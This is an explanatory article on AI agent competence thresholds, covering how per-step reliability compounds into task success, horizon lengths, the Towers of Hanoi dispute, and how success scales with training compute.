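# Per-step reliability and apparent competence thresholds in AI agents

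## What an agent competence threshold is and why it is disputed

An agent competence threshold, or competence floor, is a level of model ability below which AI agents almost always fail at their tasks and above which they often succeed. The idea comes from early tests of agents, in which weaker language models scored close to zero on tasks that took many actions, while somewhat stronger ones worked. Researchers disagree about whether this pattern marks a real boundary in ability or follows from the way small error rates build up over a long task.

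### Agents, scaffolds and steps

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, which engineers call a scaffold or a harness, lets that text trigger actions. The software developer Simon Willison, who had long avoided the word "agent" as too vague, settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, 2025). Tools are functions that the program can execute at the model's request, such as a web search, a file edit or a terminal command. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness, which composes the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools and keeps track of the state of the work.

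In each round of the loop, the scaffold assembles a context from the instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads the context and produces a response. If the response names a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. A response that names no tool ends the task. A study of a research prototype, *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), prints the complete loop in 18 lines of code. That loop has a maximum number of rounds, and an agent that reaches the maximum stops with an error. This matters for scoring because an agent can fail by running out of rounds, without any single disastrous action.

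An agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold, so a claim that a model is below the floor for agents always assumes a particular scaffold. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, picks a suitable scaffold for each new model using a small set of practice tasks before the real test, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A scaffold can also lower a score. In the tests behind *LOCA-bench* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude 4.5 Opus did worse inside Anthropic's own agent framework than without it. Judging from the logs, the likely reason was that the framework encouraged the model to hand work to subagents. On some tasks the model launched many subagents without the tools they needed, then had to start again with much of its context already full.

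A step is one unit of an agent's work that an observer can judge right or wrong, such as a tool call or an update to a running total. Per-step reliability is the probability that the agent does a step correctly. End-to-end success is the probability that it completes the whole task correctly.

A figure for per-step reliability means little without knowing what was counted as a step, and that is partly a matter of choice. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) counts a tool call, a stretch of reasoning and a final answer each as one step. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), on robots, allows exactly one tool call per turn because the consequences of physical actions are hard to foresee. An agent that must rename a variable in ten files can make ten edits or write one command that changes all ten, so the same result can take ten steps or one. On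 the same work in *AgencyBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 took 89 turns on average, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 64 and Gemini 3 Pro 37.

A long task is fragile only if its steps also depend on one another. METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A mistake in one problem would not affect the other 999. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

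### An early gap, from 2023

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a well-documented early case, tested 27 language models on eight kinds of interactive task. One kind came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house in which the agent must carry out instructions such as putting a pan on the dining table. These tasks took about 35 turns each, and the score counted only those the agent completed. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, completed 78% of the 50 test tasks, while its predecessor GPT-3.5-turbo completed 16%. Of the 19 models with freely downloadable weights, nine completed none and the best completed 12%.

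The household tasks were the longest of the eight kinds and showed the widest gap. The table lists all eight kinds in order of length, with results for GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Code Llama 34B, the open model with the highest overall score.

| Task | Turns (approx.) | What the score measures | Code Llama 34B | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shopping | 5 | Reward | 52.1 | 64.1 | 61.1 |
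| Database queries | 5 | Tasks completed (%) | 14.0 | 36.7 | 32.0 |
| Operating system | 8 | Tasks completed (%) | 2.8 | 32.6 | 42.4 |
| Web browsing | 10 | Steps correct (%) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 29.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 15 | Overlap with the right answer (F1) | 23.5 | 25.9 | 58.8 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 25 | Share of the plot recovered (%) | 0.7 | 10.5 | 16.6 |
| Card game | 30 | Win rate (%) | 8.4 | 33.7 | 74.5 |
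| Household tasks | 35 | Tasks completed (%) | 4.0 | 16.0 | 78.0 |

GPT-4 was slightly behind GPT-3.5-turbo at five turns but completed almost five times as many tasks at 35 turns. This is roughly consistent with errors accumulating with length, but the relation is loose. The puzzles do not fit the pattern, and Code Llama nearly failed the operating-system tasks at only eight turns. The tasks also differ in kind, and the scores do not all measure the same thing.

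The household results also show no sharp cutoff when all the models are included. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude completed 58% and 54% of the tasks, the smaller Claude Instant 30%, and the remaining commercial models between 16% and 20%. The scores of zero are also imprecise. With 50 tasks, each one is worth two percentage points, and a model with a true success rate of 5% would still have about a one in thirteen chance of completing none.

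Liu and colleagues also found that, across the models, 64% of household runs ended because the agent chose an action outside the permitted set. Another 22% ended at the turn limit or in endless repetition. The scaffold was bare, so the models reasoned only briefly before each action, had no second attempts, and saw only about the last 3,500 tokens (word fragments) of their own history.

### Agents in late 2026

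Those models are now outdated. Coding agents came into wide use in early 2025, and *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 39% of economists used them regularly. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure agents on work that takes a skilled person more than 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

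Results in daily work are more modest. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may come from staff choosing better what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the same months. The technologist Ramez Naam takes such numbers as proof that benchmarks are misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he calculates that estimates of the task length agents can handle at 80% success, when based on METR's benchmark, reach 33 times what OpenAI's agents manage in practice.

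Competence also varies sharply between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. If a competence threshold exists, one system can be above it for one kind of work and below it for another.

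### Two readings of the gap

On one reading, the threshold is real. An agent has to keep to an output format, choose among permitted actions, remember what it has done and change course when stuck, and a model that lacks any one of these skills may get no use from the others. Liu and colleagues leaned towards this reading in 2023, suggesting that the open models lacked some of the necessary skills, or at best had only a subset of them at the same time. The reading fits a wider claim about emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani set out that claim in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) and wrote that one could not predict the sudden gains by extrapolating from smaller models.

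On the rival view, ability rises smoothly and the scoring produces the jump. A score that counts only finished tasks gives no credit to an agent that gets 34 steps right and makes a mistake at the 35th. If steps fail independently and no errors are repaired, the end-to-end success rate is per-step reliability raised to the power of the number of steps. On that assumption, success rates of 16% and 78% over 35 steps correspond to per-step reliabilities of about 95% and 99.3%, a difference of only about four percentage points. METR's 2025 paper on software tasks also suggests gradual improvement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the length of task that leading models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and it attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

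The two readings predict different single-step results for weak models. If the threshold is real, weak models should get some kind of step wrong nearly every time, whereas if the scoring produces the jump, they should get most steps right and fail only because tasks have so many. The household results fit either account. A model that chooses a forbidden action may be unable to follow the list of permitted ones, or it may slip once in twenty turns. In web browsing, the only AgentBench task scored step by step, GPT-4 scores 29% and both weaker models score 20%, a much narrower gap than in the household tasks. That slightly favours the scoring explanation, though it is a different task, and even GPT-4 got most of the steps wrong.

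### Sharpness, predictability and practical importance

People who argue about the threshold tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether success rises sharply, whether anyone could have predicted the rise, and whether it matters in practice.

How sharp a threshold looks depends on what is plotted on the horizontal axis. Success may rise steeply as per-step reliability goes from 95% to 99%, but slowly with training compute (the total amount of calculation used to make a model) if each further point of reliability takes a lot more compute. Gaps between the available models can also make the rise look sharper. Testing only GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 would show a jump from 16% to 78%, but the Claude models' scores fill part of that gap.

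An abrupt change is predictable if an observer could have known about it in advance, as with water freezing at a known temperature. End-to-end scores provide little of the information needed for such predictions when models score near zero. Nine open models scored zero on the household tasks, so their scores don't show which was closest to working. Measuring single steps might have ranked them and shown how far each had to go. A rise in end-to-end scores can therefore surprise people who track only finished tasks, even when people who track single steps expected it.

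The practical importance of a threshold depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An agent that almost puts a pan on the table is no use to a person who wants it there, so for that person a jump in finished tasks is real, whatever its cause. Yet an agent can also be worth using well before it succeeds most of the time. OpenAI's agents left more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unfinished in October 2026, but The Rundown AI reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. A success rate below one half may be enough where people can easily check a result and try again, but an unsupervised agent with access to a bank account would need a far higher one.

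The location and shape of the floor also matter for policy. Some proposals would cap the compute used to train a model, to keep AI systems from acting as agents while still allowing less autonomous uses. Such a cap works as intended only if there is a fairly sharp floor and regulators can tell how much compute it corresponds to. If success rises smoothly instead, a cap at any level still permits agents that can do shorter or easier tasks, and regulators have to judge how much agency to allow. A better scaffold could also raise a model above the floor after training. Compute is also only a rough guide to competence. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on as much text as Llama 2 13B, using roughly five times the compute, but the two models scored 0.78 and 0.77 overall on AgentBench.

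## How per-step reliability multiplies into task success

An agent with a per-step reliability of 99% completes a two-step task with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. Every further step multiplies the result by 0.99 again. If a task has n steps, and the agent does each one correctly with probability p, the end-to-end success rate S is

S = p^n

This holds if the task succeeds only when every step is right and the outcome of one step has no bearing on the others. When errors are rare, a simpler expression gives nearly the same answer. The natural logarithm of p is close to −(1 − p) when p is near 1, so

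S ≈ exp(−n(1 − p))

An agent that takes n steps with per-step reliability p makes n(1 − p) errors per run on average. If that average is one, the agent finishes without an error about 37% of the time, whether it takes 100 steps with a 1% error rate or 10,000 steps with a 0.01% error rate. This figure comes from approximating the chance of an error-free run as e^(−n(1 − p)). *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a short proof that the approximation is always slightly too high.

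| Per-step reliability | Errors expected in 50 steps | Success over 50 steps, exact | Success over 50 steps, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% | 8.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5% | 60.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 95.1% |

These three agents look much alike on single steps. Over 20 steps, the weakest makes one error on average, and the other two probably make none. But on a 50-step task, the weakest nearly always fails and the strongest nearly always succeeds.

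The rule gives the same answer however the work is divided, as long as p and n refer to the same steps. Ten steps at 99% reliability are equivalent to one larger step at 90.4%. A value of p measured on small steps, such as single tool calls, therefore can't be combined with a count of larger steps.

### Lusser's law

Engineers met this rule during the Second World War. According to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), the first ten V-1 missiles, which were German flying bombs, all exploded on the launch pad or came down too soon, in the English Channel, although their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. The builders brought in the mathematician Robert Lusser as a consultant. He showed that if a system works only when all its parts work, its reliability is the product of their reliabilities. Engineers call such parts "in series" and the rule Lusser's law,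 but according to *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* (Jones, 2015), historians now think the law rests on earlier V-1 work by Lusser's colleague Erich Pieruschka. The formula S = p^n is the special case in which all the parts are equally reliable.

Lusser later joined Wernher von Braun's rocket programme in the United States. He calculated that the Apollo plan to reach the Moon would fail, announced his conclusion and went home to Germany. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969. Jones writes that cautious estimates of component failure rates had made the chance of success look far too small, and NASA came to put less weight on such calculations.

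The exponent magnifies errors in estimating p as well as real differences in p. A system of 1,000 parts in series works 37% of the time if each part is 99.9% reliable, and 90% of the time if each is 99.99% reliable. Forecasting an agent's success on long tasks is difficult for the same reason. Distinguishing those two reliabilities takes thousands of observed steps, since even 10,000 steps would produce only about ten errors at 99.9% and one at 99.99%.

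### Horizon length

One can also turn the formula around and ask how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length, H. Setting p^H equal to the required success rate s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When per-step reliability p is close to 1, the horizon length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) steps. Each tenfold cut in the error rate therefore makes the horizon about ten times as long.

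| Per-step reliability | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

One more percentage point of reliability adds more steps to the 50% horizon when reliability is already high. Going from 90% to 91% lengthens the horizon by less than one step, from 6.6 to 7.3. Going from 98% to 99% doubles it, from 34 steps to 69. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress falsely appear to be slowing, because small gains on a single step can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. They offer the formula as an illustration, and in their own experiments models' reliability did not stay constant over a task.

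The last column of the table matters most to anyone who wants to run an agent unsupervised. Under this formula, the horizon at 99% success is 1/69 of the horizon at 50%, whatever the value of p. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) gives a ratio of about 1/70 for tasks measured in human working time, and adds that each further nine of required reliability (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by another ten. An agent that finishes 69-step tasks half the time has an error rate of 1% per step. To finish the same tasks 99% of the time, it could average only one error in about 6,900 steps.

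### What the rule takes for granted

The formula assumes that every step is needed, errors are independent, reliability is the same at every step, and mistakes are never corrected. Real agents break all four assumptions, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate their task success.

Many of the steps an agent takes are unnecessary. It may look up the same fact twice or read a file it never uses, and a mistake in one of these steps does no harm. Failures also add steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Taking n from an agent's logs therefore overstates how many steps the task required.

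*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the product rule. It tested 19 models on simulated business software, with tasks such as renewing an expired password token and then fetching a reading. The models attempted subtasks separately and in chains of up to 20. Multiplying the success rates on the separate subtasks gives a predicted success rate of 41% for the longest chains, but the models completed 74%. That figure excludes a group of chains that no model passed. Including them lowers it to 61%, still well above the prediction.

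Part of the gap probably comes from subtasks that a chain did not really require. Subtasks were designed to have few dependencies on each other, and successful runs on the longest chains took a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. Errors in delivering the answer are another likely cause. In 77% of the failed runs on the remaining chains, the agent put the software into the correct final state and failed only in delivering its answer. A chain requires one final answer, but the product counts the risk of a bad delivery 20 times because each of the 20 separate tests requires its own answer.

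When errors depend on each other, task success can be much higher than it would be with independent errors, or somewhat lower. An agent that is 99% reliable on each of 50 steps succeeds in 60.5% of runs if its errors are independent. If all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, it succeeds in the other 99%. If no two errors ever fall in the same run, each one spoils a different run and success drops to 50%, about ten points below the independent case.

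*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs by ten models, whose average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones. For most of the models, this was a steeper fall than the formula p^n predicts. The paper attributes this to positively correlated errors, because an agent that has made a wrong decision or formed a wrong hypothesis tends to stick with it. But the formula already counts a run as failed at its first error, so what the agent does afterwards cannot push success below p^n. A better explanation would be that steps in longer tasks are harder, or that models become less reliable as the record of their work grows. Average success fell further to 50.5% on long tasks, but was slightly higher, at 52.1%, on very long ones.

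The assumption that every step is equally reliable fails most clearly when a task contains a few hard steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the winning strategy for two puzzles and had them make each move in a separate call, with no memory of earlier moves. In the Towers of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had a uniformly low error rate of at most 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two rows of coloured pieces by slides and jumps, o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but once the puzzle reached a certain size, it failed more than half the time on a handful of them. The hard moves mostly differed between models.

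A chain with one hard step succeeds less often than its average per-step reliability would imply. If 49 steps are each 99.9% reliable and one is 50% reliable, the chain succeeds 48% of the time, whereas 50 steps at the average reliability of 98.9% would succeed 58% of the time. Making the 49 easy steps perfect would raise success only to 50%. An agent like this has a real weakness at one step, which its average reliability would hide.

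Agents, like people, can notice a failed command and try again. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of such repair in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using Anthropic's Claude to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error. These results show that agents miss many chances to repair their errors, but they can't show how often repair works because the sample leaves out every run that an agent rescued.

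### When tasks differ in difficulty

Per-step reliability can also vary from one task to the next, which has the opposite effect to a hard step within a task. Suppose an agent's per-step reliability is 0.999 on half of its tasks and 0.9 on the other half, and every task takes 50 steps. The agent completes 95.1% of the easy tasks and 0.5% of the hard ones, for an average of 48%. Putting the mean reliability of 0.9495 into the formula gives only 7.5%. The formula is correct for each kind of task separately but underestimates success on the mixture, because failures on the hard tasks don't lower the success rate on the easy ones.

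The mixture also changes how success falls with length. The average is 67% at 10 steps, 48% at 50 and still 41% at 200. Most of the decline comes early, when the hard tasks fail. Of the runs without an error after 50 steps, 99.5% are on easy tasks. The hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, therefore falls over time in the pooled data, even though the agent is no more reliable at step 50 than at step 1 on any given task. Forethought raises the possibility that a similar effect may explain why people's success on long tasks falls more slowly than a constant hazard rate would imply. The data pool people of different ability, so the overall success rate would fall more slowly even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

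The figures from *APIFlow-Bench* show a similar effect. The models passed 93% of individual subtasks on average, and 0.93 to the 20th power is 23%. But multiplying the separate pass rates for each subtask instead gives 41%, most likely because some models and simulated worlds had much higher rates than others.

Inferring per-step reliability from task success is risky for the same reason. Someone who saw the 48% success rate and assumed that all tasks were alike would infer a per-step reliability of 98.5%, which is wrong for both kinds of task. The estimates for AgentBench's household tasks, about 95% for GPT-3.5-turbo and about 99.3% for GPT-4, depend on the same assumption. GPT-4's score of 78% could also come from a model that always completes 39 of the 50 tasks and never completes the other 11.

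### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

In the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the length and squares the chance of success. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves the puzzle 97% of the time with 5 disks (31 moves), 77% with 8 (255 moves), 36% with 10 (1,023 moves) and 2% with 12 (4,095 moves). Plotted against the number of disks, success appears to collapse even though the model's per-move reliability stays the same.

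A collapse of this kind set off a dispute in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on four puzzles of adjustable size. These models write out a long chain of thought before answering. Beyond a certain puzzle size, which differed between models, accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the Towers of Hanoi, the fall began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also started to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. The researchers thought these results might reflect a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

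Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and the models scored zero for not solving them. Models writing out Hanoi solutions sometimes stopped and explained that the list would be too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Lawsen also calculated that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token would produce a flawless 10,000-token answer, about the length of a ten-disk solution, less than 37% of the time. Lawsen doubted that this set a real limit, arguing that models can recognise their own limitations and adapt.

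In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the largest Hanoi ones but defended their conclusion. They pointed out that the models failed well within their output limits and made their first wrong move early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. They did not let the models write programs instead because they wanted to know whether models could carry out the steps themselves.

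The early mistakes are good evidence against the idea that the models merely ran out of room or chose to stop, since a shortened list would be correct as far as it went. But they are not evidence against compounding, because a model with 99% reliability per move makes its first error within 69 moves half the time, whether the full solution has 255 moves or 1,023. Compounding also explains why giving the models the algorithm did not help, since a model that can already produce the plan gains little from being given it. Sinha and colleagues note that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, and conclude that the failures were in execution.

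However, the formula with one fixed p does not fit the results. If the first error typically comes at about move 40, per-move reliability is around 98%, and the success rate on the 31-move puzzle with five disks should be about 53%. But Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Its per-move reliability must have varied with the size of the puzzle.

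Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek's R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from a model's choice of words, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out random sampling as the main source of the errors, but a model without randomness can still make mistakes that add up. Each number of disks has only one starting position, so repeated attempts at temperature zero are essentially the same attempt, and one repeated mistake is enough to take the score from 100% to zero.

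Later work has mostly favoured the execution account of Hanoi, but with a formula other than p^n. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) kept the puzzle at ten disks and varied only how many moves the model had to write. They supplied an explicit algorithm and labelled the disks at random to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy collapsed as before, but p^n fitted the data poorly because errors within one answer were correlated.

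In this account, a model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, is slightly off throughout the answer. These deviations accumulate as the text grows, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model might plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with p^n for two imaginary models that both succeed half the time at 100 steps.

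| Steps | Independent errors (p^n) | Accumulating errors (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

When errors accumulate, success stays high for longer and then falls more steeply. This is closer to what happened in the Apple experiments, where a model could be almost perfect at 31 moves and nearly always fail at 255. p^n can therefore understate how sharp a threshold looks as tasks get longer. Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted most of the eight kinds of repetitive task they tried. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they forced the model to use a single method, the formula fitted again.

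The moves do not seem to get harder as the stack grows. In the tests for *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a separate model call made each move, and the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks increased. The main problem therefore seems to be writing the whole solution in a single answer.

In River Crossing, by contrast, the models had trouble with the moves themselves. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up study, also criticised the use of unsolvable versions, but most models were already failing with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Compounding alone would bring success below 5% in 11 moves only if per-move reliability were under about 76%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically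 went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of the larger versions in training.

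## How sharply success rises as models grow

The product rule gives an agent's success on a task of a given length. A competence floor concerns the other variable: the task stays fixed and the model improves. The simplest assumption is that per-step errors fall as a power of training compute, as many other measures of a model's error do. Each tenfold increase in compute then divides the error rate by the same factor. Writing ε for the per-step error rate and C for training compute,

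ε = a·C^(−b)

The constant a sets the error rate at the starting point, and the exponent b sets how quickly compute reduces it. With b = 0.5, a hundred times the compute cuts the error rate to a tenth. Substituting this into the approximation S ≈ exp(−nε) gives success as a function of compute:

S = exp(−n·a·C^(−b))

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses the same formula with model size in place of compute. The formula assumes that per-step reliability improves smoothly, which may not be true of every kind of step.

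### Longer tasks shift the curve without steepening it

Let C₁ be the amount of compute at which an agent makes one error per run on average. Then n·a·C₁^(−b) = 1, so C₁ = (n·a)^(1/b), and the formula becomes

S = exp(−(C/C₁)^(−b))

The number of steps n now appears only inside C₁, and making the task k times as long multiplies C₁ by k^(1/b). On a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase in compute covers the same distance, this shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape. The table shows the effect for b = 0.5 and a starting error rate of 10%.

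| Training compute (relative) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step error rate | 10% | 3.2% | 1% | 0.32% | 0.1% |
| Success over 10 steps | 37% | 73% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Success over 100 steps | under 0.01% | 4% | 37% | 73% | 90% |
| Success over 1,000 steps | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 4% | 37% |

Each tenfold increase in length moves the same figures two columns to the right.

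When compute is plotted on a log scale, success rises most steeply at 37%, and the slope there is the same for any number of steps. Let m = n·a·C^(−b) be the expected number of errors per run, so that S = exp(−m). The slope of S against ln C is then b·m·exp(−m), which is largest at m = 1. At that point S is 1/e, or about 37%, and the slope is b/e, or about 0.37b for each e-fold (2.7-fold) increase in compute.

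Longer tasks do have a sharper transition when success is plotted against per-step reliability instead of compute. On a 10-step task, success goes from 10% to 90% as reliability rises from 79.4% to 99.0%, a gap of about 20 percentage points. The gap is about 2 points on 100 steps (97.7% to 99.9%) and about 0.2 points on 1,000 steps (99.77% to 99.99%). But near 100%, each further fraction of a point takes proportionally more compute. For long tasks, this cancels the effect of the narrower gap, because the error rate has to fall by almost the same factor whatever the task's length.

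### How much compute the rise takes

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time makes 2.30 errors per run on average, and one that succeeds 90% of the time makes 0.105. Going from 10% to 90% success therefore requires the error rate to fall about 22-fold. Since the error rate falls with compute C as C^(−b), compute has to rise by a factor of 22^(1/b), or 1.34/b orders of magnitude.

| Exponent b | Compute to go from 10% to 90% success | In orders of magnitude | Compute to do tasks ten times as long |
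|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 times | 1.3 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 480 times | 2.7 | 100 times |
| 0.25 | 230,000 times | 5.4 | 10,000 times |

The curve is also lopsided. Raising success from 0.1% to 10% requires cutting errors only threefold, while raising it from 90% to 99.9% requires cutting them about 105-fold. With b = 0.5, the first improvement takes nine times the compute and the second about 11,000 times. Any threshold in this model is therefore at the low end of the curve, where an agent can move from near-certain failure to occasional success quite abruptly. It can then take a very long time to become dependable.

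### Measured values of the exponent

Few researchers have measured b for agents, and the best available estimate comes from time horizons. Under the product rule, the 50% horizon is about 0.69/ε steps, so it grows as C^b. If the number of steps in a task is proportional to the time a person needs for it, b can be estimated from how horizons grow with compute.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family are trained in nearly the same way, so most of the difference between them comes from compute. The researchers estimated that time horizon rises as compute to the power 0.454. At that value, raising the success rate from 10% to 90% takes roughly 900 times the compute, and handling tasks ten times as long takes about 160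 times as much.

The fit was good, but the evidence is thin. After an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its compute, a single shared slope explained 95% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, over about four orders of magnitude. Whitfill and colleagues had only two families, inferred many of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and tested the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR usually does. The line also flattened towards the largest models, and a curve whose slope fell with compute fitted better, so the exponent may be lower for today's much larger models.

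Experiments on ordinary benchmarks give even lower values of b. For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained a large set of models at Apple and fitted accuracy on twelve benchmarks with the formula −log(accuracy) = A/C^α. This is the success formula above with A in place of n·a and α in place of b. The published table seems to list transformed coefficients. Converted back, they imply exponents from about 0.13 on WebQS, a set of factual questions, to about 0.37 on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. Raising accuracy from 10% to 90% takes 3.6 orders of magnitude more compute with an exponent of 0.37, and more than ten with an exponent of 0.13.

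These figures describe whole questions, and a benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions flattens its average curve. The exponent for any one kind of question could therefore be higher than the benchmark's. Agent benchmarks have the same problem when their tasks differ in length. If half the tasks take 10 steps and half take 1,000, with b = 0.5, scale must grow by 5.7 orders of magnitude to raise average success from 10% to 90%, compared with 2.7 if all tasks are the same length.

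Some errors may not shrink with compute. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, looked at 66 tasks and found that as models grew, they improved steadily on some, levelled off on others and got worse on a few. Krajewski and colleagues also tried a version of their formula with a ceiling on accuracy, since benchmarks contain faulty questions, and the fitted ceiling was between 90% and 95% on three benchmarks. A small permanent error rate would matter much more to an agent. If 0.1% of steps go wrong however large the model, success can never exceed about 90% on 100-step tasks or about 37% on 1,000-step tasks. Success on longer tasks would then level off at a lower rate, as well as starting to rise only at a larger model size.

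Plausible values of b therefore range from below 0.2 to about 0.5, and none of them comes from counting agents' errors step by step across a wide range of compute. Sinha and colleagues did count errors step by step, but they chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes from any one family.

### Why a gradual rise can look like a jump

People saw a threshold in agents' scores despite this shallow slope partly because, as with AgentBench, there were gaps between the tested models and the tests had few tasks. Suppose a developer releases three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, and b is 0.454. If the smallest completes 1% of a set of tasks, the next completes 20% and the largest 57%. A test with 50 tasks has a 61% chance of giving the smallest model a score of zero, and the published scores would then be 0%, 20% and 57%. Ruan, Maddison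 and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that a smooth but fairly steep curve can appear discontinuous when a plot has only about five models spread over many orders of magnitude.

Larger tests would help only for agents near the threshold where successes start to appear. At ten expected errors per run, an agent succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts, so no affordable benchmark could distinguish it from an agent that can't do the task at all.

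How sharp the rise looks also depends on the range of models available. In the first three columns of the first table, success on 10-step tasks rises from 37% to 90%, which looks like steady progress, while success on 100-step tasks rises from almost zero to 37%, which looks like the arrival of a new ability. Both are parts of the same curve, and existing models happen to cover the upper part for short tasks and the lower part for long ones.

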